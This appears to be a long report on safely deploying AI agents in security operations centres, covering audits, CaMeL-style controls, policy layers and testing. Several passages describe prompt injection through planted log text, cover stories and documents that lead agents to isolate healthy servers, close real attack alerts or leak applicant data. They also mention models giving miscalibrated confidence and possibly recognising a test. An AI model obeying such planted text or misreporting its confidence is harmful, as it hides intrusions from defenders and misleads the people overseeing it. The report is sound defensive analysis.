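Rechecking a random sample of the alerts the AI closes finds some of its mistakes, but slowly. If the AI wrongly closes an average of 0.3 attack alerts a day, and reviewers recheck 5% of closed alerts and catch every error in that sample, they find 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 mistakes a day. They would find the first after about 67 days on average, by which time the AI would have wrongly closed about 20 attack alerts. The audit also has a 5% chance of finding nothing in its first 200 days. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the errors in the sample, as Anthropic's testers did, the average wait would be about 490 days.

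The company can shorten the wait by checking the riskiest closures first, which may include those where searches found no records. Across the five common methods Tsegai and colleagues tested, such investigations accounted for about 19% of correct closures but 35% of missed attacks. If the same proportions held here, reviewers could check about 26% of these closures by devoting the whole audit to them.

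| How the company uses the same number of checks | Average wait for the first miss |
|---|---|
| At random | 67 days |
| All on closures with empty searches | 36 days |
| Four-fifths on empty searches, one-fifth at random | 40 days |
| All on a tenth of closures that holds half the misses | 13 days |

The last row is hypothetical and shows how much a better warning sign would help. A company might find one by combining empty searches with failed or skipped ones. The company should also prioritise alerts about important accounts and servers, where a miss would do the most harm.

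If every check went to the empty-search group, reviewers would never see the other 65% of misses. Keeping a fifth of the checks random adds only four days on average and covers every kind of closure. The random checks also give the company an unbiased estimate of the overall miss rate, although with so few misses the estimate would take a long time to become precise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports combining targeted and ordinary review in a different field, US food benefits. In its simulations, reviewing only the cases an AI had flagged brought 17 to 21 jurisdictions to their error target, depending on how well the AI and the reviewers performed. Adding ordinary review raised that to 24 to 27.

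Auditors can reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's, since nobody is waiting for an answer. The company can also test auditors by planting known errors among the items they review and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. If auditors find 10 of 20 planted attacks, their true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%, and the company should expect the real audit to take about twice the time given in the table.

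## Which technical limits contain a wrong or misled agent?

Reviewers often miss a model's mistakes, and nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore text planted by an attacker. A company therefore has to assume that its agent will sometimes propose a wrong action that nobody catches. Technical limits outside the model restrict how much damage that action can do.

### One request to isolate a server

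Suppose an attacker writes a log entry that leads a SOC agent to conclude that a healthy payment server is infected. The agent sends a tool call to isolate the server. Several controls can prevent this call from causing an outage.

The service that receives the call first checks the caller's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a registry of approved agents, so that services can reject any agent or key that isn't listed. The misled agent passes this check because it is the company's own agent. A separate identity still helps, because staff can revoke the agent's access without locking out an analyst whose account it would otherwise have used.

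The agent also needs a credential that allows isolation. If it holds a permanent administrator password, it can isolate servers at any time, and so can anyone who steals the password. The Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and, for high-impact actions, are issued only when the agent needs them. An agent that is only reading alerts could not then isolate anything.

An agent's permissions can change during a shift, so the service should check them at every call. In a hypothetical case from the Directorate, a customer support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check. For the payment server, a new check might show that an analyst has already closed the case.

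*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design in which the model chooses an action, such as blocking an internet address, and supplies the address, but never writes the command itself. Ordinary code checks the format of the address and inserts it into a prepared command. A policy layer then decides whether to allow the action on a given server. An attacker who misleads the model can change the address but can't add a second command.

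A format check won't catch a wrong target, because the payment server's name is valid. The policy layer also needs a list of critical servers and a rule that sends any request about them to a person. The Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

If the payment server is missing from the list, limiting the number of actions the agent can take can still contain the damage. The constrained-action design caps the actions in each cycle and enforces a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. If a company allows three isolations an hour and staff notice the problem after two hours, the agent can take down at most six servers. The same cap would seriously hinder the SOC during a fast ransomware attack, when it may need to isolate hundreds of machines in minutes, so staff need a quick way to raise the cap.

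A company can also split the work between agents. The Directorate suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that reads logs would then have no account that can isolate a server, although it could still mislead the agent that has one.

### Undoing the action

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that can take reversible steps by itself, such as ending a login session, but needs a person's authorisation for permanent ones, such as wiping data. The agent must attach an undo script to each action it proposes, which the analyst can run with one click. The system also tries each containment step on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server.

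*AIR* (2026) applies incident response to the agent's own mistakes. Its rules detect an unsafe action, contain the effects and restore the earlier state. The system then writes a new rule to stop similar plans.

A system needs less certainty before it acts if the action can be reversed. In the earlier cost example, wrongly shutting down a payment server cost $200,000, so isolation was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above about 29%. If a tested reversal script shortens the outage and cuts that cost to $20,000, the threshold falls to 20,000 / 520,000, or about 4%.

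Being able to reverse an agent's action only helps if someone notices the mistake. If an agent wrongly takes a payment server offline, staff will soon hear about it. A wrongly closed alert is easier to reverse, since an analyst only has to reopen it, but usually nobody looks at it again. A policy that classifies actions only by whether they can be undone would therefore wrongly treat closing alerts as safe.

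### CaMeL: planning without reading the evidence

The controls so far examine an action after the model has proposed it. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to stop planted text from adding actions to the plan at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work, building on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to use two models:

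1. The privileged model sees the analyst's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the evidence. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, such as a log entry, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the name of a machine.
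4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, policy code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The agent can then take only the steps in the program, and untrusted text can't add new ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. If an analyst asks for a review of blocked web requests, the program will contain no step that changes DNS records, so Tenet's attack on Cloudflare should fail.

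The labels deal with a different problem, where a legitimate step uses details supplied by an attacker. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts an email address from a message. The address stays labelled as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a policy can block sending anything to it. A SOC can't refuse every untrusted value, because it learns the names of most suspicious machines from untrusted logs. One of the CaMeLoT rules instead requires the agent to confirm the machine with a separate tool before isolating it.

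CaMeL offers much less protection against wrong verdicts. Suppose the program isolates the server if the quarantined model classifies the alert as malicious, and otherwise closes the alert. An attacker can plant a false explanation that makes the model answer "harmless", so the program closes the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity because both branches were already in the program.

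The software may also fall short of the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition. Policies that rely on the label would then allow calls they should block.

### What CaMeL costs

Planning before reading is awkward for security investigations, because an analyst usually picks the next search after seeing the result of the last one. This restriction caused most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks. After reading a result, the agent needed another step that its program did not include. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that some tasks are impossible under strict separation, because the required steps are written in untrusted data. An investigator who has to follow the instructions in a supplier's incident report would face this problem.

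The program may also continue with the wrong data. In some trials, one agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or period and returned records for a similar one. The requesting agent's program continued with those records because the agent had written it before seeing the answer. In a SOC, this could lead an agent to close an alert after checking the wrong hour.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in industrial asset management. It reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs in advance, but it is still substantial.

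They also ran 949 prompt injection trials per model on a different set of tasks. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had few successful attacks to prevent on the newest models. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model. The main reason to use CaMeL despite its drawbacks is to protect against future attacks.

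Policies can also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. The system completed only 49. Many failures came from poor plans, but in at least 17 cases the policies blocked the plan.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to retrieve job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a coworker on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

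The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The third agent's program included a new step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same thing could happen in a SOC if a triage agent summarises a log and passes the summary to a response agent.

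Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator might send the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient" and attach the summary as a value that the receiving agent's planner does not receive. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, this extra protection reduced the share of asset-management tasks completed by less than one percentage point.

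### Rules for a whole response plan

Some mistakes are visible only in the plan as a whole. Isolating a server may be fine if the incident response team has approved it, and a ticket is a problem only if nobody resolves it. CaMeLoT checks for unapproved isolation and unresolved tickets before the agent acts. It converts the agent's plan, written as a program, into a map of every path the program could take, and verification software compares each path with the company's rules. If a path breaks a rule, the software returns it to the model for revision of the plan.

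Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security operations centre (SOC) agent and seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the team deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. But it shows that software can find a missing step, such as a required search, before the agent starts work.

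*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) checked response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the plans by choosing from five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine. The models couldn't carry out any of them.

SOCpilot's verifier, which is ordinary code, checked each plan against four rules. Two required approval to isolate a machine and to restore one. A third required collecting evidence before restoring a machine, and the fourth required isolating a machine when there were clear signs that an attacker had remote control.

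Each model drafted one plan per incident with the rules in its prompt and one without. The share of plans that broke a rule was:

| Model | Rules not in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why the same text made Claude so much worse. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that a model will follow a policy just because it's in the prompt.

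The verifier changed 56% of the 800 plans. It removed 466 unapproved actions, of which 431 would have restored a machine and 35 would have isolated one. It removed no step that the SOC's analysts had taken in the same incident. The pattern stayed nearly the same in three reruns.

The study's method nearly guaranteed its finding that the plans lost no useful steps. Barbieri and colleagues didn't have the SOC's approval logs, so they inferred approval from the tasks that analysts had recorded. The number of removed actions equals the number of restorations and isolations that the models proposed but the analysts hadn't carried out, so the verifier could hardly have removed a step the analysts had taken. Some of the removed actions may also have been worth taking. SOCpilot can hold an unapproved action for a person to consider instead of deleting it, which would probably suit a real SOC better.

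The study is good evidence that code can enforce an approval requirement consistently, but the real incidents triggered only the two approval rules, not the other two.

### A policy for closing alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested limits on a model's power to close alerts. The test used a simulated company with 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them.

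Ordinary detection software combined suspicious signals into alerts and gave each alert a risk score. In the first experiment, a model then read every alert and could close it. Canale tried Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about three. But of the 39 attacks the software had detected, Gemini 4 closed every alert about 12 (31%), and Flash-Lite closed every alert about 17 (44%), so analysts would never have seen these attacks.

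Canale then built a system in which a fixed policy limits what the model can decide:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without the model seeing it.
3. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and can close one only if it states at least 90% confidence that the alert is harmless.

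Canale also improved the detection software, tuning its rules and linking signals from related accounts and machines.

| Set-up | Simulations | Share of all attacks that reached analysts | False alarms a day | Attacks erased by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detection software, no model | 1 | 53% | 32.7 | None |
| First detection software, Gemini 4 | 1 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Improved detection, no model | 3 | 61% | 17.8 | None |
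| Improved detection, policy and Gemini 4 | 3 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of 25 |
| Same system, new simulations | 3 | 57% | 5.8 | 4 of 23 |

In the first three simulations of the full system, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25. Those 25 were too few to show that it never would, and in three new simulations it erased 4 of 23. Over all six simulations, Gemini 4 erased about 8% of the attacks it was allowed to judge, but under 2% of all the attacks the software detected. The policy helps largely by leaving the model few attacks to judge. However, the model removed only about two-thirds of the false alarms under the policy, compared with 90% without limits.

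Most of the improvement over the first experiment came from the improved detection software, which gave the model better evidence and often raised several alerts about the same attack. When Canale replayed the first three simulations with that software but no limits on the model, Gemini 4 erased only four of the 127 attacks. The policy's confidence and risk thresholds saved those four. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

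Having several alerts per attack also helped against deliberate deception. Canale had a second model write cover stories in the fields an attacker controls, such as a claim that the engineers who keep the company's services running had authorised a debugging session. The model revised each story after seeing the verdict. In the original set-up, it got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the cases Flash-Lite had previously kept open, within eight attempts. Against the full system, it failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but those attacks had also raised alerts that the attacker couldn't edit.

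The confidence threshold works only if the model states its confidence accurately. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model trained for this task, which stated 90% confidence in every answer. The threshold therefore never stopped the model from closing an alert, and the model erased 15 of the 25 attacks. After a second round of training, it still stated 90% every time but erased none, apparently because it had become more cautious about closing alerts. A company would need to check that a model's confidence is calibrated before relying on the threshold.

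### Unfamiliar attacks and real logs

No policy can catch an attack that the detection software never flags. In the first three simulations, the full system caught 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of the types left out of tuning. Gemini 4 made no difference to either figure. The overall catch rate of 61% therefore depends heavily on how many attacks are of the types used in tuning.

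The detection software did even worse on real records. Canale ran several versions on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a red team, a group that tests defences by attacking them. With at most 100 false alarms a day, only one alert correctly identified red-team activity, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. Canale attributes this partly to having only one kind of log, since the software works by linking evidence from different systems. On records from one computer in a US defence research exercise, one version caught all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day.

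Canale designed the simulated company, the attacks, the detection software and the policy, so all four may share the same assumptions. The simulated company also had every log and inventory the software needed. It faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would, so most of the alarms that reached analysts were real. At a realistic attack rate, false alarms would make up much more of their work. Canale calls the positive results best cases and has published the code and results so that others can test the system under less favourable conditions.

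### Permitted harm and faulty rules

An action can satisfy every rule and still cause harm. If the policy lets an agent isolate any ordinary laptop, an attacker could trick the agent into isolating the laptop of the analyst investigating the attack. If the agent can block outside addresses, the attacker could get it to block a supplier's. Limiting how many laptops or addresses the agent can act on helps only partly, because one well-chosen target may be enough to do harm.

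The rules may also be wrong, because they depend on inventories of which machines are critical and who owns them, and these go out of date. In Canale's simulations, one version of the detection software raised 64% more false alarms without the list of devices. A policy layer with an old list might isolate, without requiring approval, a server that was used for testing last year but now handles payments. A simulated copy of the network, like the one in SENTINEL-RL, would have the same problem if nobody had updated it.

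Companies can test fixed rules much more easily than a model, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request. But a faulty rule also repeats its error every time, and an attacker who discovers the fault can rely on it.

### Useful access and slow approval

Tight permissions can remove the reason for having an agent. An agent that can search only one log will miss attacks that involve several systems, and one that needs approval for every search saves little time. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs struggling with this trade-off. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would exclude much of the work SOCs want agents for.

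Giving an agent broad access to read and narrow access to act is a reasonable compromise. The agent can follow an investigation across systems without being able to change them. But security logs can contain passwords and personal data, so the company still needs to control where the agent can send what it reads.

Approval also takes time, which an intruder can use. Canale simulated human review and automatic isolation, using the verdicts from a model working without the later policy. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, and staff had 76 reviews a day. When the system automatically isolated machines after a confident verdict, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell to 6 a day. But the company contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity.

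The automatic system contained fewer attacks largely because it also let the model close alerts. A company could instead let an agent isolate ordinary laptops immediately but send alerts to a person unless a strict policy allows the agent to close them. This would require more reviews than the fully automatic system but should keep much of its speed.

For critical servers, a company could approve a short isolation in advance. The policy layer might disconnect a server for ten minutes while it calls the analyst on duty, then reconnect it unless the analyst extends the isolation. In case nobody answers, the company must decide beforehand whether ten more minutes offline would do more harm than ten more minutes with a possible intruder. For a payment server, the answer may differ between a quiet night and the busiest shopping day of the year.

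## What testing justifies giving an AI system a task?

Even with technical limits in place, a company has to decide which tasks its AI may handle. An acceptance test is the series of checks a buyer carries out before putting a system to work. For a SOC, a sensible order is:

1. Define the task and how much loss the company can tolerate.
2. Replay known attacks.
3. Run the system beside analysts, with no authority.
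4. Attack the system.
5. Grant it limited authority.
6. Retest after any change of model, instructions or tools.

A system that fails an early step does no harm, because it can't yet close an alert or isolate a machine.

### The task and the tolerable loss

A task such as "Close failed-login alerts from employee laptops without review, using the login and EDR records" is narrow enough to test, unlike "Triage our alerts", because it specifies which alerts the system handles, what evidence it uses and its authority to act without review.

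The tolerable loss is harder to define. In the earlier cost example, closing an alert was worthwhile if the chance that it came from an attack was below about 1 in 10,000. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, an agent could meet that threshold while missing about 9% of the attack alerts, or about 330 a year. Meeting the threshold means only that closing alerts costs less than investigating them all, which few companies could afford anyway.

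The company therefore also needs a limit on the total. Suppose it will tolerate one missed attack alert a month. If it receives about 300 a month, the AI may miss at most 1 in 300. The company should write this limit down before testing starts, because people are tempted to relax a limit that a promising system has just failed to meet.

### Replaying a planted intrusion

Elastic, which sells a SIEM and AI agents to go with it, has published a detailed example of a replay test. A simulator fills a live copy of Elastic's product with records of an attack on a Windows machine. In the attack, a program posing as a Bluetooth service loads a backdoor called Chrysalis. Each model then runs in the same agent, with the same data, tools and instructions.

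Each model receives 21 prompts, three for each of seven skills: analysing alerts, investigating users and machines, threat hunting, writing detection rules, writing automated workflows, triggering workflows, and carrying out several steps in order. The first prompt for each skill is clear, the second resembles an ordinary request from an analyst, and the third is vague or slightly misleading. In alert analysis, for example, the third prompt is a question about whether the alerts, described as "noise", are a false positive. The tools are real, so the agent opens an actual case or Slack channel if the model calls for one.

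Elastic's test software records every tool call and its result, then replaces the models' names with labels such as "Model A" and "Model B" before a person or another model grades the answers. Grades run from 1 to 10, but an answer without the required tool calls can score at most 6, even if it is correct. A model that labels a file malicious without looking it up may be right only by chance, and on another day it could label a malicious file clean with the same confidence. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately, so they don't lower the quality score.

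The table shows some of Elastic's scores from November 2026. Attack Discovery is a separate test in which a model must sort about 95 alerts into the eight intrusions that caused them.

| Model | Alert analysis | Threat hunting | Several steps in order | Attack Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6.3 |
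| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.8 |

A company that chose a model by overall ability, or bought the newest one, could easily end up with one unsuited to its task. GPT-6 Astra is among the best at threat hunting but falls below Elastic's standard for alert analysis, where it scores lower than the older GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1's score of zero is outside the 1 to 10 scale, so the model probably gave no usable answer.

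These are a vendor's results on its own product, and they rest on very little data per skill. Each model answers three prompts about one intrusion, apparently once each, so a gap of two points could be luck. Because the intrusion is always real, a model that called every alert an attack could do well in alert analysis, although it would be useless for closing false alarms. Elastic advises against a model only if it scores 5 or below, so one that skipped the required lookups could score 6 and avoid the warning.

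Another problem is that a model may recognise the planted file. Elastic gives it the fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by convention so that people can test them. This keeps real malware out of the test and guarantees the same lookup result every time. But EICAR is well known, and a model that recognised it could reasonably conclude that this was a test and answer "clean", which Elastic's answer key would mark as wrong. This may partly explain why some newer models score lower on alert analysis, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

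A company building its own replay test should include several unrelated attacks and, for each one, harmless activity that looks similar. It should also include attacks that look legitimate. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 2023 breach of the phone software company 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. Intruders put malicious code into a genuine, signed update, and some customers mistook the alerts for false alarms. An AI that gives too much weight to a valid signature would make the same mistake, and the noisy scans that dominated ALERT-BENCH would not reveal it.

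### Have the newer tests fixed the old faults?

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four widely used security benchmarks, one from Microsoft, two from Meta and one from the Rochester Institute of Technology. It finds that they measure isolated tasks, while a SOC works through a queue and has to decide what to look at next. Some use multiple-choice questions, where somebody has already asked the right question and selected the evidence. Many results come from a single run, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. All four use language models to write questions or grade answers, sometimes models from the same company as the one being tested. They also draw on well-known material that the tested models have probably seen in training.

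SentinelLABS belongs to SentinelOne, which sells competing security products, but anyone can check these criticisms against the benchmarks' published designs. SentinelLABS's conclusion that models struggle with long investigations is more dated. The best score it cites from Microsoft's benchmark is 0.368 out of 1, while newer models earned over 90% of the points in the Splunk contest.

Elastic's test deals with the first two criticisms fairly well. The model has to choose its own tools and use them, and the test software runs any workflow the model writes instead of asking a grader whether it looks right. Blind grading also helps, although a language model grader may still prefer answers written in its own style.

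The test still has other faults. Elastic had already published an account of the Chrysalis attack, so a model may already know what happened. Several prompts name the affected machine, which removes the hardest part of many investigations. The scores also don't measure how soon the company would have contained the intruder, which SentinelLABS considers a better measure of security than correct answers.

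### The same model on another run

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network and security supplier Cisco, tested how much results vary across 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. All the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each combination received the same 80,054 log records and rated them on a scale from 0 (real) to 100 (artificial). The records were artificial, so a higher score was better.

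For each combination, Talos ran a panel of four reviewers: a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network analyst and an endpoint analyst. All four were the same model with different instructions. The panel's score was the average of their scores, and Talos repeated the exercise five times.

| Model and reasoning setting | Median score | Lowest to highest | Cost per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00 to 98.00 | $55.48 |
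| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25 to 89.50 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25 to 77.50 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 65.00 | 53.00 to 76.00 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ultra | 58.75 | 48.25 to 71.50 | $18.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00 to 74.00 | $0.39 |

GPT-5.6 Sol on its high setting usually scored in the high eighties but fell to 70.25 in one round. A company that tested it once would probably have missed the drop. Even five rounds are too few to rule out such failures, because a model that fails badly in one round out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five rounds without a bad failure.

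More reasoning usually cost more but didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna got worse with each increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher on its high setting than on medium, but its score dropped 9.5 points at the next setting up. Some of these differences may be noise, since the ranges for Terra's low and ultra settings overlap almost completely.

Sometimes the models gave no usable answer. On its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 15 of 29 attempts and never completed a full panel. Talos left Claude Fable out of the main test because the model's safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even on an account that Anthropic had verified for security work.

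Talos says it chose this task because it needs many of the same techniques as incident triage but produces a single number. All the logs were artificial, so a model inclined to suspect everything would score well without skill, and Talos included no real logs to detect this. The scores are good evidence that results vary with the run, the setting and the instructions, but they don't reliably show which model would triage alerts best.

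### How many cases are enough?

If a system's true miss rate is *p* and the test cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that misses 11% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 25 in a row. So after a test of 25 attacks with no misses, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 11%. This makes it less surprising that Canale's policy system erased 4 of 23 attacks after erasing none of the previous 25.

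| Attacks tested, none missed | True miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |

The company that can tolerate one miss in 300 therefore needs about 900 independent attacks without a single miss.

This test also often rejects good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. A fairer test allows a few misses and uses more cases. To show a rate below 1%, the company needs 473 cases if the system misses one and 628 if it misses two. It has to set the number of cases in advance, because otherwise it can keep adding cases until the result looks good.

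A perfect test result is less convincing when it comes from the best of many versions. Suppose a team writes 20 sets of instructions, each of which would miss 10% of attacks on average, and tests each on 25 attacks. If the results are independent, there is about a 77% chance that at least one version will miss nothing. The team should choose the best version using one set of attacks, then test it on another set that nobody has used.

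Test cases are rarely independent. If 299 alerts come from 30 attacks, and the system treats all the alerts from one attack alike, the company has only about 30 independent cases. If the system misses none, the company can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Running one attack 299 times measures how consistently the system handles that attack, not how many kinds of attack it can recognise.

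The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but attackers deliberately choose ones that don't. Suppose a system misses 1% of attacks overall, and in every missed attack the intruder creates a new administrator account during a software update. An attacker who discovers this can use the same method every time, and the miss rate for that attacker will be close to 100%. The old result also describes a system that is no longer in use if the supplier changes the model or an analyst rewrites its instructions.

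### Running beside the analysts

Next, the AI judges live alerts but can't close them, while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. This shows how well the system handles missing logs, odd internal software and the company's own habits, which a replay test usually leaves out. It also measures running costs. Elastic Security Labs ran two designs in parallel over 36,822 real conversations and found that a specialised workflow cost $0.69 per alert, compared with $3.42 for a single agent with 14 skills.

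Measuring misses in live use is slow, though. A company that suffers one intrusion a month would need about 25 years to collect 299. It can measure false alarms in a few weeks, but it has to estimate the miss rate mostly from replayed and planted attacks.

Somebody also has to establish which verdicts were right, and old labels are a risky guide. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, among computers found to be infected in live scans, EDR software had already marked 51% as mitigated. This figure covers only infected computers, so it doesn't show what share of all such labels are wrong. But a company that graded an AI against these labels would reward it for closing alerts about computers that were still infected.

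Elastic's experience shows how hard such testing is even with live cases. Its own SOC reports that the AI's verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct without a change of model. "Correct" means the verdict matched the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. The company gave its agents three new kinds of information: the instructions attached to each detection rule, personnel data such as whether an employee is about to leave, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases from the same rule over the past 30 days.

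Analysts see the AI's verdict before they choose. After the improvements, Elastic also added a Slack button that closes a case, fills in the notes and records that the AI was right. Before the change, analysts were ignoring the AI's summaries, so their decisions were more independent. Some of the rise to 92% may therefore come from analysts agreeing with the AI more readily.

The feedback can also preserve a mistake. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes a real attack as harmless. The agents are instructed to treat the analyst's decision as the truth, so they are more likely to call the next similar alert harmless too. If a busy analyst accepts that verdict, it will be recorded as another correct answer.

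The base rate of false positives also matters. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. A program that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time for that rule. The 92% is fair evidence that the agents can predict what Elastic's analysts will decide, which is useful for getting through a queue, but it is weak evidence about missed attacks.

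A better design hides the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. A second analyst then settles the disagreements and reinvestigates a sample of the cases where the first analyst and the AI agreed, since both may be wrong.

### When should the AI close a case by itself?

Elastic's SOC has also decided to let AI close 12% of cases by itself, according to *Articles by Maggie Musquez*. Musquez, an automation engineer at Elastic, broke down the AI's accuracy by its reported confidence and published the database query so that other companies can run the same analysis on their own cases. Leaving the other 88% to people is a cautious start. But a query of case records can presumably only compare the AI's verdict with the analyst's, so the accuracy at each confidence level would have the same weaknesses as the 92% figure.

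Grouping verdicts this way is the standard check of calibration. For example, the AI should be right in about 90% of the cases where it stated 90% confidence. SentinelLABS notes that in one of the benchmarks, models made systematic errors when rating the severity of software flaws, and that tests of accuracy alone don't reveal whether a model is confidently wrong.

A threshold can work even if the AI's stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as higher confidence reliably means fewer errors. Suppose the AI closed 1,200 cases with at least 95% confidence, and careful checking shows that 1,194 were harmless. The AI was right 99.5% of the time, better than it claimed, but 1 in 200 closed cases was an attack. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 rate that made closing cases worthwhile. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 closed cases and find no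 attacks.

Some suppliers set a fixed threshold instead. AgileBlue gives an example in which its AI judges a case benign with a confidence score of 80 and closes it after ten minutes. If new alerts change the verdict or push the score below 80, the case goes to an analyst. The delay is a sensible precaution, since an intruder may set off more alerts in that time. But if a score of 80 meant an 80% probability, one in five cases closed at that score would not be benign. The rule is therefore safe only if the score greatly understates the probability that a case is benign, or measures something else. Customers can find out whether the rule is safe only by checking closed cases.

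Elastic describes a workflow in its product that classifies alerts and closes false positives, and says customers can adopt it at their own pace. Before a customer turns on automatic closure, it should compare the AI's verdicts with its analysts'. It should choose the threshold for closing alerts using one month's cases and check it on the next month's, because a threshold will look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

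### Penetration tests aimed at behaviour

In a conventional penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a company's systems and report how they did it. They succeed if they steal a password, take over a server or reach data they shouldn't see. An attack on an AI triage system can succeed without any of this happening. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of a security operations center (SOC) assistant that retrieves a document containing planted instructions, lowers the severity of a serious incident and never passes it to an analyst.

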